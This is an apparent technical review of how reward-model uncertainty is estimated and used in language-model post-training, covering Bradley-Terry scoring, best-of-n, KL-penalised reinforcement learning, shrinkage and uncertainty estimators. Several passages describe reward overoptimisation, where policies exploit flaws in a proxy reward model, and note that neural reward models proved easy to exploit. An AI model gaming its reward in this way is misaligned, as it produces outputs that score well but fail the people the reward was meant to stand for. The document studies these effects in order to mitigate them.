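# Reward-Model Uncertainty in Language-Model Post-Training: Where It Is Used, Where It Is Dropped, and Whether It Matters

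## How a reward score is made and where it goes next

Post-training is the set of stages that turn a language model, which at first only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. Some of what developers want from an assistant can be checked, such as the result of a sum, but much of it is a matter of human judgement, such as whether an explanation is clear or a refusal reasonable. For that part, developers usually collect judgements on a limited number of answers and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a second neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is then used in place of human judgement on a great many answers that no person has read.

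A reward score can be wrong, and the error can be larger for some answers than for others. Reward-model uncertainty is an estimate of how large that error may be. The estimate is useful only if a later stage of training can take it as input, and most accept only one number per answer.

### From a preference to a score

The raw material is usually the preference pair: one prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer an annotator preferred. Comparisons of this kind are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. To get from comparisons to scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score r and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

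P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the model predicts that annotators will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

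Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that training should arrive at. (A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers.) So a score of 2.0 means nothing on its own, and the uncertainty that matters is in the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt.

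The 73% describes how often annotators would pick A if both scores were right. It doesn't measure how far off those scores may be. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, uses the standard names for these two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If a hundred people choose between a two-line summary and a full-page one, both accurate, they may split evenly, and ten thousand more labels would only confirm the split. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data reduces it. A reward model trained on English conversations may give a letter in Welsh a score that is badly off, and a few hundred Welsh comparisons would help. In both cases the reward model might return two equal scores, and hence a probability of 50%, so the output doesn't show whether the tie is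 well established or the model lacks the knowledge to judge.

Label noise can be large even where a definite true score exists. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true ones and drew labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of their 300,000 labels, 33.6% marked the lower-scoring answer as preferred.

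### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The kept answers follow a different distribution from the model's original answers. Researchers measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over answers from the new distribution. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

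*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n−1)/n, a formula that much of the literature had given as exact. At n = 16, the bound is about 1.8 nats. It is close to the actual divergence when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, but it can be very loose otherwise. In the paper's smallest example, the model chooses between two equally likely answers, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats, however large n is.

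Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective rewards high scores and charges for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training, π_ref the reference policy and β the price of each nat of divergence. The objective has an exact solution:

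π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The term Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, so the effect of a scoring error also grows exponentially with the size of the error. If the reward model overrates one answer by half a point, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored rival are 1.6 times too high with β = 1 and about 148 times too high with β = 0.1.

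Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that, for very long answers, best-of-n nearly coincides with this solution when n equals the exponential of the permitted divergence. The proof relies on strong simplifications, including the assumption that the language model picks each word independently of the words before it. Still, it gives a reason to expect that any problem with a reward score will affect both methods.

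Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it sums over every possible answer. Training instead approaches the solution in small steps, each of which samples some answers, scores them, and makes the better ones a little more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced one such method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of G answers to one prompt and turns each score into an "advantage", the number that sets how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability: A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G). The standard deviation measures how much the scores vary between answers and gives no information about how far any one score may be wrong.

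Direct preference optimisation (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues) does without a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution so that the policy can learn directly from preference pairs, with β log(π/π_ref) serving as the reward.

### Overoptimisation

By 2022 practitioners had often seen that optimising too hard against a reward model makes answers worse. They had not measured the effect carefully, because each measurement would have required new human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human annotators with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its score the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They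 then optimised a policy against each of them, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, while tracking the gold reward.

The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. The gold reward followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger reward models and more labels both improved the gold reward. With fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

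The KL penalty was a weak defence. At a given divergence, the policy scored higher on the small reward model with the penalty than without it, but gold reward did not measurably improve, so the penalty's effect resembled stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. It makes some sense, though, because the penalty depends on distance from the reference policy and not on how reliably the reward model scores the answers at that distance.

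Part of the damage comes from selecting answers that were scored too high by luck. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest-scoring answers tend to have both high quality and favourable noise. When both are normally distributed with equal variance, an answer that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point better. This kind of noise shrinks the gain but cannot produce a fall, since a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation moving answers outside the range that the reward model's training data covered. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary answers that longer is better, and may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. This uncertainty is epistemic, and it is larger for some answers than for others, so an estimate of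 it could be useful.

These results all rely on a gold reward that is itself a reward model, so the experiment cannot show how far labels depart from what people really want. Gao and colleagues add that their reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to human annotators. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found overoptimisation in methods that skip the separate reward model too. They measured performance by how often GPT-4 preferred the new answers, and the same curve as for reinforcement learning fitted well.

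Aouad and colleagues returned to the effect of data quantity, which the 2022 experiments had left unclear. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but growth is very slow either way. In their theory, the achievable gain is of the order of √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence in nats. Once K passes log M, allowing more divergence adds no further gain. One could treat this as a crude way of passing uncertainty on, in which the amount of preference data sets a single limit on divergence for the whole run, without distinguishing one answer from another.

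### One answer on its way through training

The order of the training stages has changed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated into late 2026, starts from the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. That recipe teaches the model to follow instructions from examples, trains a reward model on preference pairs, and then runs reinforcement learning against the reward model. Several 2026 recipes instead train a set of specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and merge them by distillation, which trains one student model to reproduce what the specialists do. Much of the reinforcement learning now uses checkable answers and no reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because they had proved too easy to exploit. Reward models are still used for the remaining tasks, where an answer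 follows a similar path to the one in the InstructGPT recipe.

Suppose a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle. Five annotators compare an answer that recommends vinegar with one that recommends citric acid, and three prefer the vinegar answer. The labelling stage could pass on the three-to-two split and how strongly each annotator felt. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to reduce such information to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. These labels don't distinguish a three-to-two vote from a unanimous one.

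After training on many such pairs, a standard Bradley-Terry reward model gives a similar answer about vinegar a single score, 1.30. A reward model could instead give a probability distribution or an interval, such as 0.7 to 1.9, or an ensemble of reward models trained for the same task could give several scores.

In the selection step, the vinegar answer has the highest score of sixteen sampled answers, and the runner-up has 1.25. By the Bradley-Terry formula, annotators would prefer the winner to the runner-up about 51% of the time, even if both scores were exact. This step usually keeps only the winner, though it could keep both answers, or all sixteen with their scores. If the score goes into reinforcement learning, it is converted into an advantage. That advantage could be given less weight when the score is uncertain, but plain GRPO uses it without any measure of uncertainty.

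Distillation adds another step between the reward score and the model being trained. If the student trains on selected answers as text, the kettle answer that won by 0.05 counts as much as one that won by three points, unless someone attaches a weight. Other forms of distillation train the student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over each next word. With a perfectly trained teacher, one could use the exact solution given earlier to recover the reward from these probabilities, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how reliable that reward was. An uncertainty estimate dropped before the teacher is trained is therefore lost unless someone stores it separately.

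Evaluation comes last. A judge, often another language model, compares the finished model's answers with those of an older version. The result is usually just a win rate, though it could include an interval that allows for the judge's mistakes. Using the original reward model as the judge would be misleading. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n beats a single sample at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% at n = 16. When ties are rare, the win rate is close to this limit for any score used both to select the answers and to judge them, so even random scores would give about 94%.

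At each of these steps, we can check whether an estimate of the score's uncertainty is passed on with the score. It is harder to tell whether passing it on would make the finished model better, as measured by something other than the reward model that trained it.

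## When uncertainty about the reward changes the best choice

Even if a reward model returned a complete and correct probability distribution over the true reward of every answer, later training stages would, under fairly natural assumptions, need only the mean of each distribution. A pipeline that passes on only the mean would then lose nothing useful. To justify passing on more information, one would have to identify which of these assumptions fails.

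### When the average is enough

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an expert's behaviour, but many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) therefore computes a posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the evidence. It proves that the best policy is the one that is optimal for the posterior mean, the average of that distribution.

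A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, and the weights don't depend on the rewards. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so a policy's average value under the posterior depends only on the posterior mean reward. Policies therefore rank in the same order under any two posteriors with the same mean, even if one is narrow and the other very wide. Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for a family of loss measures, but the argument above proves it only for the measure that adds up the losses at different states. The others combine losses nonlinearly, so the spread of the posterior can affect the ranking.

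The same argument applies to the KL-penalised objective used in post-training. Write E_r for the average over the posterior and μ(x, y) for the posterior mean of answer y's reward. Then:

E_r[ E_π[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] = E_π[μ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term contains no reward, so averaging over rewards leaves it unchanged. In the other term, the averages over rewards and over answers can be taken in either order. The right-hand side is therefore the ordinary objective with μ as the score, and the exact solution given earlier still holds with μ in place of r. By the same reasoning, best-of-n sampling should keep the answer with the highest posterior mean reward. Training one policy for each plausible reward function and averaging the policies would be worse by this measure, because each policy depends exponentially on its reward.

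The argument makes five assumptions, each of which can fail in practice. It assumes that the score is a posterior mean, that this mean is correct for the answers the policy ends up producing, that every later step uses the score linearly, that the developer wants the highest average reward, and that no further information will arrive.

### Scores that are not posterior means

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it is worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are each worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates overstates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, the average overestimate is about 2.

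The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed an error in the simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

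An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. The chooser is in the opposite position, knowing the estimate and needing the average true value that goes with it, which is the posterior mean. Smith and Winkler's remedy is therefore to rank options by posterior mean. If true quality has mean m and variance s², and the score adds normally distributed noise with variance e², the formula is:

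posterior mean = m + s²/(s² + e²) · (score − m)

This fraction, the shrinkage factor, moves a noisy score most of the way to the average and leaves a precise one almost unchanged.

Suppose two answers to the same prompt are drawn from a population whose true quality has mean 0 and variance 1. One answer is of a familiar kind and scores 1.0, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The other is unfamiliar and scores 3.0, with a noise standard deviation of 2. Multiplying the scores by their shrinkage factors, 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 1/5 = 0.2, gives posterior means of 0.8 and 0.6. The familiar answer therefore has higher expected quality, even though its raw score is two points lower.

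Shrinkage reversed this choice only because the two scores differed in precision. With equal noise, both scores would shrink by the same factor and keep their order. Readers of the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* debated whether the correction ever changes a decision, and one gave an example with boxes of gold coins. One box has an exact label of 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels are off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The highest of those nine labels is 60, so picking the box with the highest label yields 45 coins instead of 50.

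The correction can be large. *SAGE* (2026), a study of automatic prompt optimisation, estimated that the true effects of its prompt changes had a standard deviation of 1.88%, while the average standard error of a measured effect was 3.05%. At that level of noise, the correction shrinks a measured gain's distance from the average gain to about 28% of its original size.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested whether the shrinkage correction also leads to better results. A language model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. They measured results by accuracy on 600 held-out questions with known answers. When the loop selected on 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on the held-out ones. With 256 questions, the difference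 was 1 to 5 points. Shrinkage made the estimates much more accurate. In one check, the winners' average measured advantage was within 0.6 points of the held-out value with shrinkage, compared with a gap of 5.0 points without it at 16 questions.

Over whole runs, an acceptance rule based on posterior means did no better than keeping whatever scored higher. This may be partly because all the rewrites in a round are scored on the same questions, so Hu and Tang's model treats their scores as equally noisy. Shrinkage then can't change which rewrite ranks first, only whether its lead over the current instructions is large enough to accept it.

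Standard Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee that a score is a posterior mean. But the optimizer's curse is a reason to correct the score, not necessarily to pass its uncertainty to later stages. A reward model could shrink the scores itself and output 0.8 and 0.6. Later stages would then need only those scores, as long as the other assumptions held.

### Outcomes the developer wants to avoid

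An average is also inadequate when a developer cares more about avoiding very bad answers than about getting very good ones. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function that sends a robot to a target and makes it prefer dirt paths to grass. The engineer had lava-free training maps in mind and left lava out of the reward function. The robot later has to cross terrain that contains lava.

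The method treats the written reward function as evidence of what the engineer wants, not as a definition of it. A candidate for the true reward is plausible if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the written function produces on the training maps. Those maps contain no lava, so a candidate that heavily penalises lava passes this test as easily as one that ignores it, and the posterior over lava's reward is wide.

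The posterior mean reward for lava could still be close to neutral, and a robot that maximised average reward would then take a short cut across it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning with the average would ignore the uncertainty they had computed. Their robot instead draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and takes the route whose worst-case reward across that set is highest. On simulated maps with 5% lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when it had no sensor feature that identified lava. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, an example Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give.

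Worst-case rules need a reference point, and Bradley-Terry reward models don't provide one because their scores have no natural zero. Suppose one reward model gives answer A 2.0 and answer B 1.0, while another gives them 1.2 and 1.5. The lowest scores are 1.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so the worst-case rule picks A. Adding 1 to both of the first model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but the lowest scores become 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B, so the rule picks B. The average score favours A by 0.35 in both cases. A developer could fix the zero by subtracting each model's score for some standard answer to the prompt. In the robot tests, the best reference point was the typical behaviour on the training maps, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to vary between situations.

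A developer can have good reason to depart from the average score when the reward is uncertain, because a Bradley-Terry score doesn't express how much the developer values each outcome. Differences between scores are only the log-odds of a preference. Annotators may prefer a clear answer to a dull one just as reliably as they prefer a safe answer to a dangerous one, and the two score differences would then be equal even if the developer minds the dangerous answer far more. If the reward did express exactly how much the developer values each outcome, including risky ones, maximising the average would be right, and extra caution would count the same risk twice.

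### One formula with two signs

In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) ask which single number should replace the point score when a reward model returns a distribution. They call this number the effective reward and derive an optimistic and a pessimistic version.

The optimistic derivation treats exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer counts as "optimal", after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0. When r is uncertain, this probability becomes the average E[exp(r/β)] over the reward distribution. Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the starting belief about which answer to give, then yields a policy proportional to π_ref · E[exp(r/β)]. The usual solution has the form π_ref · exp(r̃/β), where r̃ is the effective reward. Setting the two equal gives:

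r̃ = β log E[exp(r/β)]

The pessimistic derivation imagines an adversary who may replace the reward distribution p with a worse one, Q, at a price of β per nat of KL divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach, counting both the average reward under Q and the price paid. The adversary's best choice is proportional to p(r) · exp(−r/β), which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting it back gives:

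r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

If the reward r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(tr) is exp(μt + σ²t²/2). Setting t to 1/β or −1/β turns the two formulas into μ + σ²/(2β) and μ − σ²/(2β).

In the example of the two answers, the posterior variances are 0.2 for the familiar answer and 0.8 for the unfamiliar one. With β = 1, the possible scores are:

| Score passed on | Familiar answer | Unfamiliar answer | Higher |
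|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 1.0 | 3.0 | Unfamiliar |
| Posterior mean | 0.8 | 0.6 | Familiar |
| Pessimistic effective reward | 0.7 | 0.2 | Familiar |
| Optimistic effective reward | 0.9 | 1.0 | Unfamiliar |

If β = 1 and the reference policy writes both answers equally often, training on the raw scores makes the unfamiliar answer 7.4 times as likely as the familiar one. Training on the posterior means instead makes the familiar answer 1.2 times as likely as the unfamiliar one, and pessimism raises that ratio to 1.6, so most of the change comes from shrinkage. At β = 0.1, the sign of the correction determines which answer is favoured. Pessimism favours the familiar answer and optimism favours the unfamiliar one, in each case by more than a trillion to one.

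These rules rest on different premises, and the preference data can't show which is right. The posterior mean suits a developer who wants the highest average reward and will learn nothing more. Pessimism suits a developer who is averse to bad outcomes, or who doubts the posterior and wants some protection in case it is wrong. Similar doubts motivate the worst-case guarantees for best-of-n, covered later. Hahami and colleagues describe the optimistic version as the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward model, but that holds only if exp(r/β) is the probability that a response is optimal. The derivation at the start of this section instead averages the reward itself, which gives the posterior mean.

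The pessimistic formula also includes, as special or limiting cases, three rules that developers already use with ensembles of reward models. It approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β falls to 0. For a normal distribution, it equals the average minus a multiple of the variance, with a multiplier of 1/(2β).

For other distributions the variance rule is an approximation, and it can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −1, so the average is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6. At β = 10 the exact formula and the variance rule both give 1.32. At β = 1 the exact formula gives 0.43 and the variance rule gives 0.60, so the variance rule penalizes the disagreement too little. At β = 0.25 the exact formula gives −0.60 and the variance rule gives −1.80, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

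Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default, because small ensembles give too little information about the distribution's shape beyond its variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five reward models. The variance must also reflect epistemic uncertainty, or the rule will penalize answers merely because people disagree about them.

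The multiplier 1/(2β) appears to need no tuning only because Hahami and colleagues, for simplicity, use the same β for the penalty on moving the policy and the penalty on the adversary. They acknowledge that the two values could differ. When they are equal, the average is a good rule precisely when β is large, but then the policy can hardly move and the choice of rule makes little difference. The paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test whether this multiplier trains better models than a tuned one.

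### When trying an answer teaches something

Optimism is better justified when the decision-maker can learn from its choices. In an example from *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020), a learner chooses repeatedly from a list of actions. One is known to give a reward of 1, another gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The unknown action's average reward is 0, so a learner that goes by averages hardly ever tries it, even though one trial would reveal its reward. If the reward is −2, the learner gets 3 less than the safe action would have given, but only once, because it never chooses the unknown action again. If the reward is 2, the learner has found the best action and can choose it from then on.

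O'Donoghue and colleagues compare methods by regret, which is how much less a method earns in total than a learner that knew the payoffs. The best possible strategy tries the unknown action immediately, and its average regret is 1.5. K-learning, which O'Donoghue introduced in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), adds an optimistic bonus to the average reward, and its regret is at most 2.2. Soft Q-learning also weights actions exponentially by reward but uses only averages, and its regret grows at least linearly with the number of actions.

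In K-learning, the bonus for an action shrinks each time the learner tries it, because each trial brings new information. In post-training against a fixed reward model, an unfamiliar answer gets the same score however often the policy writes it, so neither the uncertainty nor the bonus shrinks. Training then keeps rewarding the policy for producing answers whose reward is most uncertain. Optimism about uncertain answers therefore makes sense only if somebody collects new labels during training.

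Even without an optimistic bonus, variance matters when new information can be gathered before choosing. In the two-answer example, choosing by posterior mean yields an average quality of 0.8. If a perfect judge could first reveal the true quality of both answers, the average would rise to about 1.1. This gain of about 0.3 exists only because the qualities are uncertain, so means alone can't show which new labels would be worth paying for.

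*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an agent that doesn't yet know the true reward function but may learn it at any step. Until then, the best policy balances average reward against keeping the ability to do well under whichever reward function turns out to be correct. The balance depends on how likely the agent is to learn the true function at each step. A training pipeline could similarly store runner-up answers with their scores and error estimates, but this is useful only if a better judge might rescore them later.

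### Answers that the estimate doesn't cover

Every possible answer has a posterior mean, but developers fit any correction to the answers they have, and training moves the policy towards others. Suppose a developer measures the reward model's noise only on familiar answers, finds a shrinkage factor of 0.8, and applies it to every answer. The unfamiliar answer's score then drops from 3.0 to 2.4, instead of to its posterior mean of 0.6, and still easily beats the familiar answer's. This single corrected score is not sufficient, because it is wrong for the answers the policy is moving towards.

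Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, prove that ordinary supervised learning can approach the best possible Bayesian estimate of a reward function as the data grow. They train a network on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The network becomes accurate in the situations its training data cover, so they advise choosing training situations that match those that later reinforcement learning will visit. This is difficult with language models, because nobody knows beforehand which answers a policy will come to favour.

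An alternative is to update the uncertainty estimate during training. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a reward model that gives each answer a mean and a standard deviation. During reinforcement learning they store these for recent answers, compute each new answer's uncertainty relative to the stored ones, and subtract a penalty from its reward. The estimate can then change as the policy changes. But it still comes from the reward model's own outputs and involves no new labels, so it may miss the reward model's confident mistakes.

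### Later steps that aren't linear in the score

Many steps in a real pipeline apply a threshold to the reward score or keep only a ranking. Applying such a step to the posterior mean score generally gives a different result from averaging the step's results over the posterior, so the mean is no longer enough.

In the two-answer example, suppose the next step builds a training set and needs answers with a true quality above 0. The familiar answer has a 96% chance of meeting this standard, and the unfamiliar one has a 75% chance. If the step instead needs outstanding answers, with a quality above 1.5, the unfamiliar answer is the better choice, with a 16% chance against 6% for the familiar one. A pipeline that passed on the mean and the variance could produce either ranking, which no single score per answer can do. The standardisation in GRPO is also nonlinear, since one extreme score changes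 the advantage of every other answer in the group.

Researchers in language processing faced the same problem long before reward models. A program that labels who did what to whom in a sentence often relies on a grammatical analysis from an earlier program. Traditionally, the earlier program passed on only its single best guess, so any mistake carried over to the later one. Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006), in *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, passed on random samples instead. Each stage drew one possible output according to its probabilities and passed it to the next stage as input. The whole process ran many times, and the most frequent final output became the answer. Measured against human annotations, this did better than passing on the single best guess, both at labelling the roles in a sentence and at deciding whether one text implies another.

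The method needs no formula for how errors in one stage affect the next, and it works no matter how nonlinear the later stages are. A post-training pipeline could apply it by drawing reward functions from the posterior and running the next step with each one. This takes little compute when the step only selects among sixteen existing answers, but if the step is a full reinforcement learning run, each additional reward function requires training another model.

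## How reward uncertainty is estimated and how well it predicts error

Ordinary reward-model training produces a single set of weights, not a posterior from which to draw reward functions. No one can compute the exact posterior over a language model's billions of weights, so most estimators approximate it by letting some part of the network vary. Others instead estimate how much the labels vary.

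### Ensembles and dropout

Many settings of a reward model's weights fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, and the K members of an ensemble should end up with different ones. Their scores should then agree on answers whose quality the data determine and differ more on other answers. The average of the scores serves as the reward, and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model, gave it a new, randomly initialised final layer and fine-tuned the whole network. For each member, they also gave each comparison a random weight of 2 or 0, so that each member learned from a different half of the data. An ensemble of K members requires K training runs, storage for K networks, and K full passes to score one answer.

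Low-rank adapters reduce storage. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adjusts a large weight matrix without changing the original weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of estimators from ETH Zurich, trains eight adapters on one shared base model. Scoring an answer still takes eight passes through the model because each adapter changes layers throughout the network.

Small heads need even less compute. The base network runs once and turns the prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often a few thousand long, and each head converts the embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads with two layers of 128 units each. The ten heads in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) have only 20,480 trainable parameters in total. But all the heads use the same embedding. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one have nearly the same embedding,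 each head will give both proofs nearly the same score, and the spread across heads will not help detect the mistake.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with one network. Ordinary dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this when scoring, and treats the scores under K random patterns as if they came from K ensemble members. *RewardUQ* applies it to a policy trained by direct preference optimisation, whose log-probability ratio serves as the reward. With dropout just before the final layer, the earlier layers need to run only once per answer, though the reference policy has to run too. The spread of the K scores depends partly on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses.

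### A Bayesian linear head

A single linear head can provide a variance by formula. The score is r = θ′z, where z is the embedding and θ the head's weights. Before seeing any data, the developer assumes that the weights are normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights given the preference data and places a normal distribution around them, with a width that matches the curvature of the posterior at that point:

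H = λI + Σ w · (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)′

variance of the score = z′H⁻¹z

The sum runs over the training comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers. Each comparison adds information along the difference between its two embeddings. An answer's variance is therefore small if many comparisons varied its features, and close to the initially assumed value if none did.

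The weight w equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference probability, so a close comparison counts for more than one with an obvious winner. *RewardUQ* sets w to 1 because the exact weights change with θ, and using them would require recomputing the whole sum each time. Since w can't exceed 0.25, this gives every comparison at least four times its exact weight. The variances may still rank the answers sensibly, but their absolute size needs rescaling.

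Scoring takes one forward pass and a matrix multiplication. The formula covers only uncertainty about the head and treats the embedding as correct. Researchers have extended the Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters, including for best-of-n sampling. A spectral-normalised Gaussian process also produces a variance in a single pass, and this variance grows with distance from the training data.

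### Models that output a distribution

A reward model can also return a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, assume that each comparison draws one value from each answer's normal distribution and that the higher value wins:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If answer A's mean reward is 1 higher than the other answer's and both standard deviations are 0.5, annotators should prefer A 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they should prefer it 64% of the time. Training chooses the means and standard deviations that make the recorded preferences most probable. A second version replaces the normal distribution with a probability for each of a list of evenly spaced reward values, so an answer's reward distribution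 can have two peaks, one for each of two groups of annotators.

Either version needs only one pass. The spread is mainly aleatoric, so it need not shrink to zero even with unlimited labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues state that it is not meant to capture uncertainty from limited data.

Quantile models estimate chosen points of the rating distribution, such as the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The usual loss for that point is nine times as large when a rating is above the estimate as when it is the same distance below. Training requires numerical ratings, because a preference between two answers provides no number to compare with the estimate. Conformal methods then adjust the interval between two estimated points until it covers the desired share of held-out ratings. Their guarantee holds only for new answers that resemble the held-out ones.

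| Estimator | Trainable parts | Cost of scoring one answer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | K whole networks | K full passes | Epistemic |
| Low-rank adapters | K adapters and heads | K full passes, one base model in memory | Epistemic |
| Small heads | K heads | One pass plus K small heads | Epistemic, about the head |
| Late dropout | One network | One pass, with the last layer repeated K times | Epistemic, roughly |
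| Bayesian linear head | One linear head | One pass plus a matrix product | Epistemic, about the head |
| Mean and variance, or quantiles | One network with extra outputs | One pass | Aleatoric |

### Scores that differ while preferences agree

Preference data fix scores only up to a constant for each prompt, which can make an ensemble look far more uncertain than it is. Suppose one reward model gives answers A and B scores of 2 and 1, while another gives them 5 and 4. Both predict that annotators will prefer A 73% of the time, yet the scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 2.1 across the two models.

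The error grows if a developer builds an interval for each answer and then combines them. *RewardUQ* calculates the upper bound on the preference for A over B from the highest plausible score for A and the lowest for B. For its ensembles of heads, these scores are two standard deviations from the mean. Without correction, this method would produce an interval from below 0.1% to above 99.9% in this example, although the two models agree exactly.

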